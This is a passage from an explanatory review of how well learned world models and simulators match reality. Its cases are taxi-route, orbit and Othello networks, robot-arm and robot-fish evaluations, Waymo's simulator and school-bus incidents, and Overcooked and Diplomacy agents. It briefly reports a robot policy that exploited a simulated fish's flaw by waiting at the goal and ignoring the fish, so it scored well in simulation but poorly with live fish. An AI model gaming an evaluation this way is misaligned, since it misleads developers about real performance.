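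Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by this network's directions for 6,400 trips. Their program used real streets wherever it could. When the directions included an impossible turn, it added an imaginary street that let the route continue for as long as possible. The resulting map has streets labelled north-west that head east, and others that would need flyovers to cross their neighbours. Even with the imaginary streets, the program couldn't fit 1,987 of the trips. When the researchers put random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, the map stayed much closer to the real one, so scattered errors would not explain these results.

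The researchers forced detours to test whether this matters to a driver. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal direction it ranked lowest, always leaving a route to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
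| Shortest, with traffic | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random routes | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

A typical shortest route has nearly 40 steps, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of routes include at least one. The success rate also fell by about a third, which suggests that one detour was usually enough to make a route fail. This result is compatible with the theorem that capable agents contain world models, because the theorem assumes success at a wide range of goals.

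The network trained on random routes coped far better with detours, even though it failed the same-place test half the time, so an incoherent map doesn't always lead to failure in use. The network's advantage probably comes more from the variety of its training routes than from their number, because the traffic-adjusted set was over ten times larger than the plain one and brought no improvement. Random routes include many turns that a sensible driver would avoid, and these give the network practice that helps with detours.

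### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Kepler could predict the positions of planets from geometric patterns, such as elliptical orbits, long before Newton explained those patterns with a law of force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict the planets' next positions. For systems not in its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions.

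Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, examines how a network generalises from a few examples of a new task. If the network has organised its knowledge around the quantities in Newton's mechanics (relative positions, velocities and masses), it should easily learn any simple function of them. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples each, and in each dataset the value to predict was a different linear combination of these quantities. They trained a separate copy of the network on each dataset and compared its predictions for other orbits with those of a reference method that received the quantities directly. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

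The researchers also trained the network to predict gravitational force. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Given the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test on simulated systems, the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. Five samples of the network's predictions produced five different formulas, three of which left out distance. A simple method with access to the true state led to Newton's law all five times, so the task was feasible.

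Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas are good evidence that its predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it contains five other laws, since symbolic regression returns some formula even for predictions with no simple pattern. In a small test, the researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's path and ten force values without saying what the values were. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the remaining points were poor, although their training data surely included Newton's law.

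*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the orbit network's failure to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned only a rough spatial map, in which a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. The network could hardly have calculated a force without a reliable measure of distance.

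They then trained networks that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some noise added so that the networks learned to tolerate their own errors. The physics a network learned depended on how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, a simple readout of its internal activity recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (an R² of 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the readout recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two points are too few to trace an ellipse. A network can extend the straight line through them, but it must then correct for the planet's fall towards the sun by an amount that depends on the force.

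The network that saw 100 positions made more accurate predictions, so a developer choosing between the two by prediction error would pick the one with the poorer representation of force. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would cope better in unfamiliar situations. Their version of the problem was easier, because the sun's mass never changed and the force depended only on the planet's position.

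### The board inside an Othello network

The best-known evidence that sequence prediction can produce a usable picture of the world comes from the board game Othello. A player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A square's colour can therefore change many times, and a list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, written only as lists of squares. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. Memory can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

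They next trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the board from the network's internal activity. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, they altered its activity until a probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. The network's predicted moves then shifted towards those legal on the altered board. The edit had to cover several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board.

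Later studies strengthened the result. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that even a very simple probe can read the board if it classifies pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found board layouts in seven language models trained on the game, with up to 99% accuracy.

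These findings are compatible with the taxi and orbit results, partly because reading a network's current state is different from testing its rules for what happens next. *MetaOthello* (2026) separates the two meanings of "world model" in this way. For example, a probe could read the car's current intersection from each taxi network's activity in more than 90% of cases, but the street map implied by the same network's directions was incoherent.

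Training data explains much of the remaining difference. The taxi study by Vafa and colleagues also tested two of Li's Othello networks. The network trained on random games treated different move sequences leading to the same board alike 98% of the time, and replacing some of its moves hardly affected it. The network trained on championship games almost never passed the same-board test, and only 1% of its games stayed legal when each of its moves had a 10% chance of being replaced by the legal move it ranked lowest. However, the championship network had only about 112,000 training games, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety in the data from the effect of volume.

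Finally, a network can contain an accurate representation of the board without relying on it to learn something new. In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues trained Othello networks further to output the whole board. The networks often got some squares wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed the same next moves as the real one. On new tasks, the networks also tended to treat boards that allow the same moves alike. They seem to keep "enough of" the board for their original task. Learning to predict moves can still help with a new task. A transformer trained that way first could learn to report which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from scratch.

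### When the room changes

If random games and random routes produce better models, random data might also help in a new building. Ghosh tested this in *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026), using simulated agents that have to coordinate. In one task, two agents meet in a corridor too narrow for both, and one has to wait in a recess while the other passes. Ghosh trained world models on data in which the share of random actions ranged from 1% to 99%.

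When the rooms stayed the same and the agents began to behave in hostile ways, random data helped a great deal, cutting the prediction error on a navigation task by up to a factor of 100. Ghosh then froze the models and rearranged the rooms. The typical error rose to 1.9 times its level in the original room for models trained almost entirely on purposeful behaviour, and to 5.3 times for models trained almost entirely on random behaviour. Ghosh's explanation is that random actions take agents to more places within the training room but give them no experience of places outside it.

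The results show that the advantage from random data shrank when the layout changed, but the ratios don't show that random data made predictions worse in the new room. Each ratio is a model's error in the new room divided by its own error in the old one. A model whose error rises from 0.1 to 0.53 therefore has a higher ratio than one whose error rises from 1 to 1.9, even though it is still much more accurate.

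In another variant, Ghosh changed a rule of movement but kept the layout, and the error stayed about the same. He takes this as evidence that the errors come from unfamiliar positions rather than fragile knowledge of the dynamics. It is odd, though, that a new rule didn't affect a frozen model's error. One possible explanation is that the rule rarely applied.

The experiments also provide evidence about the proposal to build causal diagrams into world models. Models with better diagrams predicted better under hostile behaviour, but not when Ghosh compared models trained with the same amount of randomness. In that comparison, a model without any diagram did just as well. The diagram helped mainly when agents saw only part of the room or the layout changed, and a corrupted diagram was worse than none. Random actions also have a drawback, because agents that move at random in the corridor seldom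 show how two agents let each other pass.

### Physical laws in generated video

The same question arises with video generators. Suppose a model trains only on clips of balls rolling at 1 or 4 metres per second, and a researcher shows it the start of a clip with a ball rolling at 2. If the model has learned that a freely rolling ball keeps its speed, the ball will continue at 2. If it matches the nearest training example, the ball will drift towards 1. The test works only if the researcher controls every training clip, because an accurate bounce from a commercial generator might closely resemble one in its enormous collection of training video.

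Benchmarks for finished generators therefore measure something more limited. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video a pass or fail on five points, such as whether solid objects pass through each other and whether anything floats. This catches large errors, but a ball that falls 10% too slowly would probably pass. *Apple-π* (2026) is more exacting because its prompts specify quantities such as the strength of gravity, the bounciness of the objects and their initial velocities. Some call for the physical state at a particular moment, which a tester can calculate exactly.

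The output of newer generators clearly looks better. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that in a clip from Google's Veo 3, a basketball bouncing downstairs obeys gravity and deforms realistically, though this is an illustration and not a measurement. However, Wang, Deng and colleagues surveyed 200 papers for *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) and concluded that current models reproduce the visual patterns in their training data instead of solving for physical change. They list objects that appear or vanish without cause, collisions that look wrong, and identical actions that have different effects at different times.

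Wang and colleagues also found that only 6 of the 163 systems they examined let a user query the state of an object or a physical parameter while the simulation runs. With the other systems, a tester who wants to know a ball's speed usually has to estimate it from the pixels. Estimating adds measurement error to the comparison, and the tester can't measure anything hidden from the simulated camera.

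### Testing a model without an answer key

In the taxi, orbit and Othello studies, the researchers already knew the right answer, which was a street map, a law of force or the rules of a game. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their orbit probe can test only for a world model that somebody has specified. But a network may base its predictions on different quantities that are also correct. For example, a researcher who looked only for forces in Liu's network with 100 positions would have missed its nearly perfect representation of the ellipse.

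Nobody has such an answer key for a shop full of people. A developer could still use the same-place test, because it requires only two histories that lead to the same situation. The delivery robot could reach the yoghurt shelf by two different aisles, and the developer could check whether the model predicts the same next few seconds in both cases. But a customer who has just watched the robot go past may behave differently from one who hasn't, so the two situations may not be the same, and different predictions could both be right. Matching predictions can also be wrong, because a model that overestimates the floor's grip will make the same error whichever aisle the robot took. The developer will discover that error only by running the robot on the real floor.

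## Robots and cars: simulated results compared with real ones

Real robot trials are too slow and costly to settle every question, but researchers can run enough of them to check how well a world model's results match. In a *paired trial*, they photograph a starting scene, run a policy from that scene on the real robot, and run the same policy in the world model, starting from the photograph. Repeating this for several policies and many scenes gives each policy a real success rate and a predicted one. Pairing matters because scenes differ in difficulty. If the simulated robot worked at tidy tables and the real one at cluttered tables, researchers couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the model or the clutter.

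### Measuring agreement

*Pearson correlation*, written r, measures how closely the pairs of success rates follow a straight line. If xᵢ is the real rate of policy i, yᵢ is its predicted rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ).

A value of 1 means all the points lie on a rising straight line, whatever its slope or intercept. A value of 0 means there is no linear relation.

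*Mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly the simulation's ranking mistakes would be. For each policy, a researcher looks for the other policies that the simulation puts on the wrong side of it, and notes the largest difference in real success rate among them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all n policies:

MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |xᵢ − xⱼ| · vᵢⱼ ),

where vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulation orders policies i and j wrongly and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect ranking scores 0.

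Neither measure depends on whether the predicted rates are right. The table shows three invented policies and two invented simulations.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | r | MMRV | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trials | 90% | 80% | 60% | | | |
| Simulation 1 | 45% | 40% | 30% | 1.00 | 0 | 38 points |
| Simulation 2 | 80% | 90% | 60% | 0.79 | 0.067 | 7 points |

Simulation 1 scores perfectly on both measures, although its success rates are all half the real ones. A manager using it would pick the right policy but expect it to fail more than half the time. Simulation 2 is much closer to the real rates but would lead the manager to pick B.

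MMRV also gives little weight to rare accidents. Suppose one delivery-robot policy hits a customer on one real trip in 500, and a second policy does so on one in 250. Their rates of safe trips differ by 0.2 percentage points, so a simulation that ranked them in the wrong order would have an MMRV of 0.002, which looks almost perfect.

### Google DeepMind's robot arms

Google DeepMind published a large comparison of this kind in December 2025. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) further trained the company's video generator, Veo 2, on recordings of robots. The adapted model predicts the next camera images from the current ones and a planned sequence of arm positions. The robot has two arms and four cameras, and the model generates all four views together to keep them consistent. The test runs in a closed loop, in which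 the policy uses the generated images to select its next second of movement and then receives new generated images.

The researchers compared eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, with some instructions misspelled and some in Spanish. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people judged from the video whether it had succeeded.

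The simulation ranked the policies accurately in these familiar scenes, and its predicted success rates followed the real ones closely but were too low. Since the trials were paired, the simulation must have turned real successes into failures more often than the reverse. One likely reason is that the model simulates contact poorly, particularly when the gripper handles small objects. A developer could correct the low predictions by fitting a line through the paired results and using it to estimate real rates from predicted ones. This correction would require real trials and might not hold for other policies or scenes.

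The policies had learned from human demonstrations on real robots, so they could not have adapted to the simulator's mistakes. The good agreement between simulated and real results therefore doesn't show that the simulator would be safe to train in.

Choromanski and colleagues then tested altered scenes, which bear more directly on adaptability. They used an image editor to change the overhead photograph and a version of Veo to fill in the other three views to match. They then rebuilt the edited scenes as closely as they could on real tables. There were four kinds of change: a coloured cloth in the background, a small soft toy on the table, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to pick up. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials.

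For the policy that did best in familiar scenes, the simulation predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least, the cloth more and the unfamiliar object the most. Real trials broadly confirmed this, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. Because the MMRV is above zero, the simulation must have misordered at least one pair of conditions. One reversed pair among the four conditions would produce an MMRV of 0.06 if their real success rates differed by 12 percentage points. The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a positive correlation at least this strong about 7% of the time.

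The researchers also compared five policies under each kind of change. The predictions tracked the real results well for the cloths and toys. With unfamiliar objects, every policy had a low success rate, so there was little difference between them for the simulation to detect. The study therefore provides the least evidence about the change that the robots handled worst, though this is partly due to the weakness of the policies. The videos did suggest why the best policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object.

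The most practical result is that the simulation predicted unsafe behavior in a real robot. The researchers generated scenes in which a robot could follow an instruction in a dangerous way, then watched what the best policy did. It touched a person's hand when told to quickly grab a red block next to it, and closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still lying on it. The real robot made the same mistakes when the researchers recreated these scenes with props.

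Reproducing a simulated hazard on the real robot provides strong evidence, because it doesn't require assuming that the simulator is accurate elsewhere. But these are selected examples, so they don't show how many simulated hazards were false alarms or how many real hazards the simulator would miss. The number of missed hazards matters more for deciding whether a robot is safe, and simulation alone can't measure it.

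Choromanski and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An object sometimes appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another one. The model can't yet keep its four views consistent for a minute or more, and generating video still takes a lot of computing. The method also relies on people to score the results.

### A near-perfect correlation

In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report even closer agreement. Their model, HF-WM, addresses the shortage of failed attempts in robot recordings. A world model trained mostly on successes may show a clumsy grasp succeeding, which would make a bad policy look good.

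To teach HF-WM about failure, the researchers altered the commands from successful recordings, for example by reopening the gripper halfway through a lift. They had no real footage of the results, so they had the model generate several videos for each altered sequence and used automatic scorers to reward the better ones. One scorer checks whether the movement matches the commands, and the other is a commercial language model that answers questions such as whether anything floats without support. Before this training, a released cup could stay hanging in the air, and afterwards it fell. Because the correction relies on another model's judgment of what is plausible, it can't teach HF-WM anything about gravity or friction that the scorer would overlook.

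The researchers also tested how faithfully several models follow commands by inferring the commands from each generated video and comparing them with the real ones. OSCAR, the best of six competing models, had an error of 0.445 on successful attempts and 0.712 on failed ones. HF-WM's errors were 0.328 and 0.336. Most of this advantage came from parts of the design other than the special training, since HF-WM's error on failed attempts was 0.376 before that training.

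To test how well HF-WM can evaluate policies, Tu and colleagues used 540 real sessions, 90 for each of six policies from a public leaderboard. GPT-5 classified the attempts in the generated videos as successes or failures. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.983, and the rates differed by 2.4 percentage points on average. The MMRV was 0.002 rather than zero because the model predicted a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success in 90.

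The two studies tested different things, however.

| | Choromanski and colleagues | Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 8 | 6 |
| Real trials | over 1,600 | 540 |
| Source of the simulated robot's actions | the policy, responding to generated images | a sequence supplied in advance |
| Judge of success | people | GPT-5 |
| Predicted success rates | too low | within 2.4 points on average |

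HF-WM receives the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, apparently as recorded in the real session. If so, the test is a replay rather than a closed loop, because the policy never responds to the generated images. This makes the task easier in two ways. Flaws in the generated video can't change the policy's actions, and the recorded actions contain clues about what really happened. A robot that has missed a block will often go back and try again, while one that has grasped it moves on to the plate. A model could therefore learn to predict success partly from the later commands, just as a model of human driving can infer a hidden pedestrian from the driver's braking.

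A replay that needs the actions from a real trial also can't replace that trial. HF-WM's result is good evidence that the model can predict the outcome of a given series of movements, but weaker evidence that it could predict how an untested policy would behave.

Tu and colleagues tested HF-WM in a closed loop on LIBERO-90, a simulated benchmark. At each decision, a policy proposed four short sequences of movements, HF-WM predicted the result of each, and a separate scoring model picked the best. This raised the success rate from 27.8% to 30.0%. The modest improvement is consistent with the high correlation, since choosing among four similar movements is harder than ranking policies by their results over 90 sessions. But a high correlation may be a poor guide to how useful a model is for planning.

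### What six or eight policies can establish

A correct ranking of six policies is very unlikely to be luck, because random guessing would produce it only one time in 720, compared with one time in six for three policies. For a correlation of 0.983 over six policies, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.84 to 0.998. With eight policies and the same correlation, the lower limit would rise to about 0.90. The relation between simulated and real results is almost certainly strong, provided that future policies resemble the ones tested.

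The size of a correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. If a simulator's predictions are typically off by 5 percentage points, the correlation will be about 0.98 when the policies' real success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, but only about 0.71 when the standard deviation is 5 points. Developers often need to choose between two recent versions of one policy, which may differ by only a few points, so a high correlation across a mixed group from a leaderboard may not help them much.

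The real success rates are uncertain too. A policy that succeeds half the time in the long run could easily succeed in 40% to 60% of 90 sessions. HF-WM's average error of 2.4 points is smaller than this 10-point variation because the model predicted the outcomes of the same sessions, so the error doesn't show how well the model would predict the next 90. False successes and false failures can also cancel out in a policy's total.

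Predicted rates of rare accidents are hard to check mainly because doing so takes so many real trials. Even 1,600 trials without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about one in 530. If the predicted rate were one in 10,000, a developer would need roughly 30,000 trials without a collision to rule out a higher rate with the same confidence.

### A robotic fish among live fish

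Customers and pedestrians change their behaviour because a robot is there, unlike the objects on DeepMind's tables. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) used a robot guppy to test simulations of a living partner. A magnet under a shallow one-metre tank pulls a 3D-printed fish through the water, and the robot's task is to lead a live guppy back and forth between opposite corners.

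The researchers used four models of how a guppy behaves. In the simplest, the fish swims at constant speed towards its companion. Two others use established rules from biology, one based on zones around the fish and the other on social forces that attract, repel or align it. The fourth is the only learned model, a neural network trained on recordings of live guppies. The researchers trained a separate robot policy with each simulated fish, then gave each policy 18 trials of 15 minutes with live fish. They counted how many times the fish reached a goal.

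The sim-to-real gap was measured as the Wasserstein distance between the results of 18 simulated and 18 real trials. To calculate it, sort each set of results from lowest to highest, pair them in order, and average the differences between the pairs.

| Fish model used in training | Goals per trial in simulation | Goals per trial with live fish | Sim-to-real gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 60.4 | 9.8 | 51.3 |
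| Zones | 40.7 | 5.8 | 34.9 |
| Social forces | 50.9 | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Learned from recordings | 11.8 | 12.9 | 7.8 |

The first row shows a policy that adapted to a model's mistake. The simulated fish always followed the robot, so the robot learned to swim to the goal and wait there, ignoring the fish. This policy had the highest score in simulation but came third out of four with live guppies.

The learned model had the smallest gap, but the policy trained with the social-force model led live fish to about 60% more goals, even though that model greatly exaggerated how readily they would follow. Hocke and colleagues therefore distinguish a useful tactic from a realistic model. A robot can learn a tactic that works from a simulation that is wrong about its partner, but the developer will find this out only from live trials.

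In the last row, the learned model predicted the average number of goals to within about one per trial, but the gap between the two sets of results was 7.8. Nearly all of this gap comes from the variation between trials. Some live guppies followed the robot closely and others hardly did, while the simulated ones all behaved much alike. A comparison of average success rates, like those in the robot-arm studies, would have shown almost none of this difference.

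None of the models reproduced the long pauses that real guppies take, and all of them overestimated how much time a fish spends facing the robot. Live fish also lost interest, reaching about 2.6% fewer goals with each minute, whereas the simulated fish improved slightly. The researchers conclude that a better simulation would need to represent many different individuals instead of one average fish. The same presumably applies to simulating a shop, where a customer who suddenly stops in front of the robot matters more to safety than the average customer.

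When the researchers retrained the policies from different random starting points, the results varied far less than they did between fish models, so luck in training doesn't explain the gaps between models. The ranking of the models is less general, because the researchers hadn't tuned the two rule-based models to guppies, and biologists designed those models for groups, but these trials used one fish at a time. The robot could also choose a new direction only once a second and couldn't match a guppy's sudden bursts of speed.

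### Simulated roads

The public evidence about self-driving cars is weaker, because it is mainly companies' descriptions of their simulators and records of what their cars did. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced its World Model in February 2026. According to Waymo (2026), the model adapts Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to generate both camera images and readings from lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written prompt, rearrange the road, control other road users, or send the car along a different route from the recorded one.

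The main purpose of Waymo's simulator is to test the car in situations that its fleet has rarely or never met, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant. A spokeswoman told Transport Topics that this would help Waymo expand safely to "more places and new driving environments". That is a claim about adaptability, but the announcement gives no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones. Its evidence is video clips, and even realistic clips are a poor guide to accuracy. The elephant scenario is also hard to check, because hardly anybody knows how an elephant would react to a robotaxi.

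Waymo also wants to answer "what if" questions, such as whether its car could have safely driven on instead of giving way. The answer depends on whether the other driver would have braked, so the simulator needs a good model of other road users. Developers can train such a model on driving logs and score its realism against further recordings. They start the simulation at a recorded moment, run it many times, and compare the simulated speeds, distances and turns with what people did. If a cyclist waited at a junction in the recording, a model whose cyclist waits in 25 of 30 runs scores better than one whose cyclist waits in five. Over thousands of scenes, a model scores best if each kind of behaviour is as common in the simulation as on the road.

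This kind of score is useful, but it covers only how people behaved around the car in the recording. If the car being tested keeps going where the recorded car yielded, the log doesn't show what a cyclist would have done. Hocke and colleagues make the same criticism of fish models checked only against recorded paths, and they used a robot to test the fish's reactions directly. Safely testing how pedestrians react to an assertive car would be much harder.

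Public descriptions of other companies' work, such as Huawei's data collection in different cities, also leave open whether simulated results match real ones. Choromanski and colleagues cite GAIA-3, a world model from the British company Wayve, as another demonstration that edited driving scenes can help evaluate safety. Such a demonstration shows what a simulator can generate, but a developer still needs paired real drives to check whether the simulator's safety assessments are correct.

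Waymo used a simulated result to defend its car's performance after a collision in January 2026. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that its car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, whereas its peer-reviewed model predicted that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14. Nobody can check that prediction against a real event, because no human driver was in that position. If the modelled driver also started at 17 miles per hour, the comparison leaves out whether an attentive person would already have slowed down near a school. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating how Waymo's cars are meant to behave in school zones.

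### Waymo's cars and school buses

The best-documented problem on real roads involves school buses. US drivers generally have to stop when a bus is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus, then drove on before the stop arm had folded back. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, Waymo found this case by monitoring its cars on the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Its summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), attributes the investigation to media reports.

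Waymo updated its software by 17 November and filed a formal recall in December. By late January, its cars had improperly passed school buses in Austin at least two dozen times, including at least four times after the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters each week, that none of these incidents had led to a collision, and that it was confident its cars do better than human drivers.

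In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, in an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026).

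The update didn't end the problem, but it may still have reduced it, even though most of the incidents came after it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the three months before an update and 30 in the 11 months after it, 60% would have come after the update, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than half. A fair comparison would also need the number of buses the cars met in each period.

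These records don't trace the mistakes to simulation, and the most detailed account points to another cause for at least one of them. In *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes an incident on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for the bus and asked a remote assistant, a person in Michigan, whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The preliminary account doesn't mention simulation, and the NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

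There is one hint that the cars may have faced conditions their developers hadn't covered well. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that, after the first incidents, Waymo met the Austin school district to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Unfamiliar lights would be a case of distribution shift, and a simulator would expose the problem only if it reproduced those lights accurately. But the meeting doesn't establish that the lights caused the violations, and Waymo may have reviewed the lights just to be thorough.

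Waymo could check whether its simulator reproduces the real incidents. Its engineers could start simulations a few seconds before each incident, load the software the car was running, and count how often the simulated car passes the bus. If it hardly ever did, the simulator would be missing something that mattered on the road, and a successful simulated test of the new software would be weak evidence that the update worked. If it often did, simulation could have revealed the problem earlier, provided somebody had thought to test that scene. Simulating the 12 January incident would also require a simulated remote assistant who sometimes gives the wrong answer.

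## AI systems that practise on simulated people and then meet real ones

When an AI assistant sends a message, the user's reply is its next observation, so a program that predicts the reply is a world model of the user. The usual program is a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the user so that developers can train or test an assistant without recruiting anyone. An assistant that has practised with a simulator may not do as well with real people. The best early evidence that practising with modelled people helps comes from two games.

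### Cooking with a stranger

In the video game Overcooked, cooks share a cramped kitchen and have to work around each other. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified two-player version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate it and serve it for 20 points. An agent can learn the game by playing with copies of itself, the method that had already produced expert players of Go and StarCraft.

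Self-play suits competitive games because an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In one of the paper's examples, the agent chooses an option that guarantees 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when a human opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, it chooses an option that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but if the human partner makes a mistake, the pair gets 1, the worst result available.

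To give an agent a more realistic partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games in each of five kitchens. They split the games in half and trained a small network on each half to imitate the players' choices, a method called behaviour cloning. The first network was the agent's training partner. The learning algorithm treated its moves as part of the environment, so the simulation included a prediction of how a person would act. The second network stood in for an unfamiliar person in simulated tests.

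In those tests, agents trained by self-play did far worse than they had with their own copies, and the agent trained with the human model did much better. Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as high as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage over both self-play and training with a population of other agents was statistically significant.

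The self-play agents had learned habits that people don't share. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if traffic would flow in one direction for each part of the job and kept colliding with a human who came the other way until the human gave in. In another kitchen, they used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one.

The benefit was smaller with people than in simulation, probably because people adapt. Participants worked out where the agent kept walking and stayed out of its way, which the cloned partner never learned to do. The simulation therefore exaggerated how badly the self-play agents would perform with people.

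A planner that relied on the human model was more fragile. It did well in simulation when it had an exact model of its partner. When it planned with the first network but played with the second, it got stuck in loops, although both networks had learned from the same kind of games. The researchers had also made the planner's human models deterministic to save computation, which may have contributed to the problem, as the lack of randomness did in the simulated Doom games.

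Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the cloned partner, which behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, may have produced the main result mainly by exposing the agent to more situations. They think this is unlikely, because training with a population of agents should then have had a similar benefit, and it didn't. But *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) lends the idea some support. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, an agent trained to handle many different conventions scored slightly higher on average than an expert human partner.

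Training an agent with varied simulated partners helps only if their goals include the ones real people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent whose training partners used different methods but all pursued the highest score. When a human partner preferred to make tomato soup, the agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

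### Predicting rivals in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players who are both partners and rivals negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. A player will misjudge the others by expecting them to play perfectly, and may miss an obvious opportunity for betrayal by expecting them only to repeat past behaviour.

Meta's Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* in 2022, combines the two kinds of prediction. An imitation model trained on recorded games estimates what a human would do in the current position after the messages exchanged so far. A planner then adjusts this estimate towards moves that would benefit the player. In simplified form, the predicted probability of a move a is

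p(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ),

where τ(a) is the imitation model's probability, Q(a) is the move's expected value to that player, and λ determines how closely the prediction stays to human play. Suppose the imitation model gives an ally a 30% chance of attacking, and an attack would be worth 2 points more to the ally than keeping the peace. With λ at 10, the prediction rises only to 34%, but with λ at 1 it rises to 76%. Because each player's best move depends on everyone else's, the planner repeats the calculation for all the players until it has a consistent set of predictions. It then chooses Cicero's own move, and a language model writes messages to support the plan.

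Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that the complete system could play successfully with strangers. The results don't show how much keeping predictions close to human play contributed, because Cicero also had a strong planner and could negotiate in fluent English.

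Later games suggest that much of Cicero's success came from tactics. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on two dozen games between Cicero and people, with more than 200 hours of human play. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but was weak at persuasion and deception. This suggests that a system can predict a person's next move well without knowing how to change that person's mind.

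### How closely simulated customers resemble people

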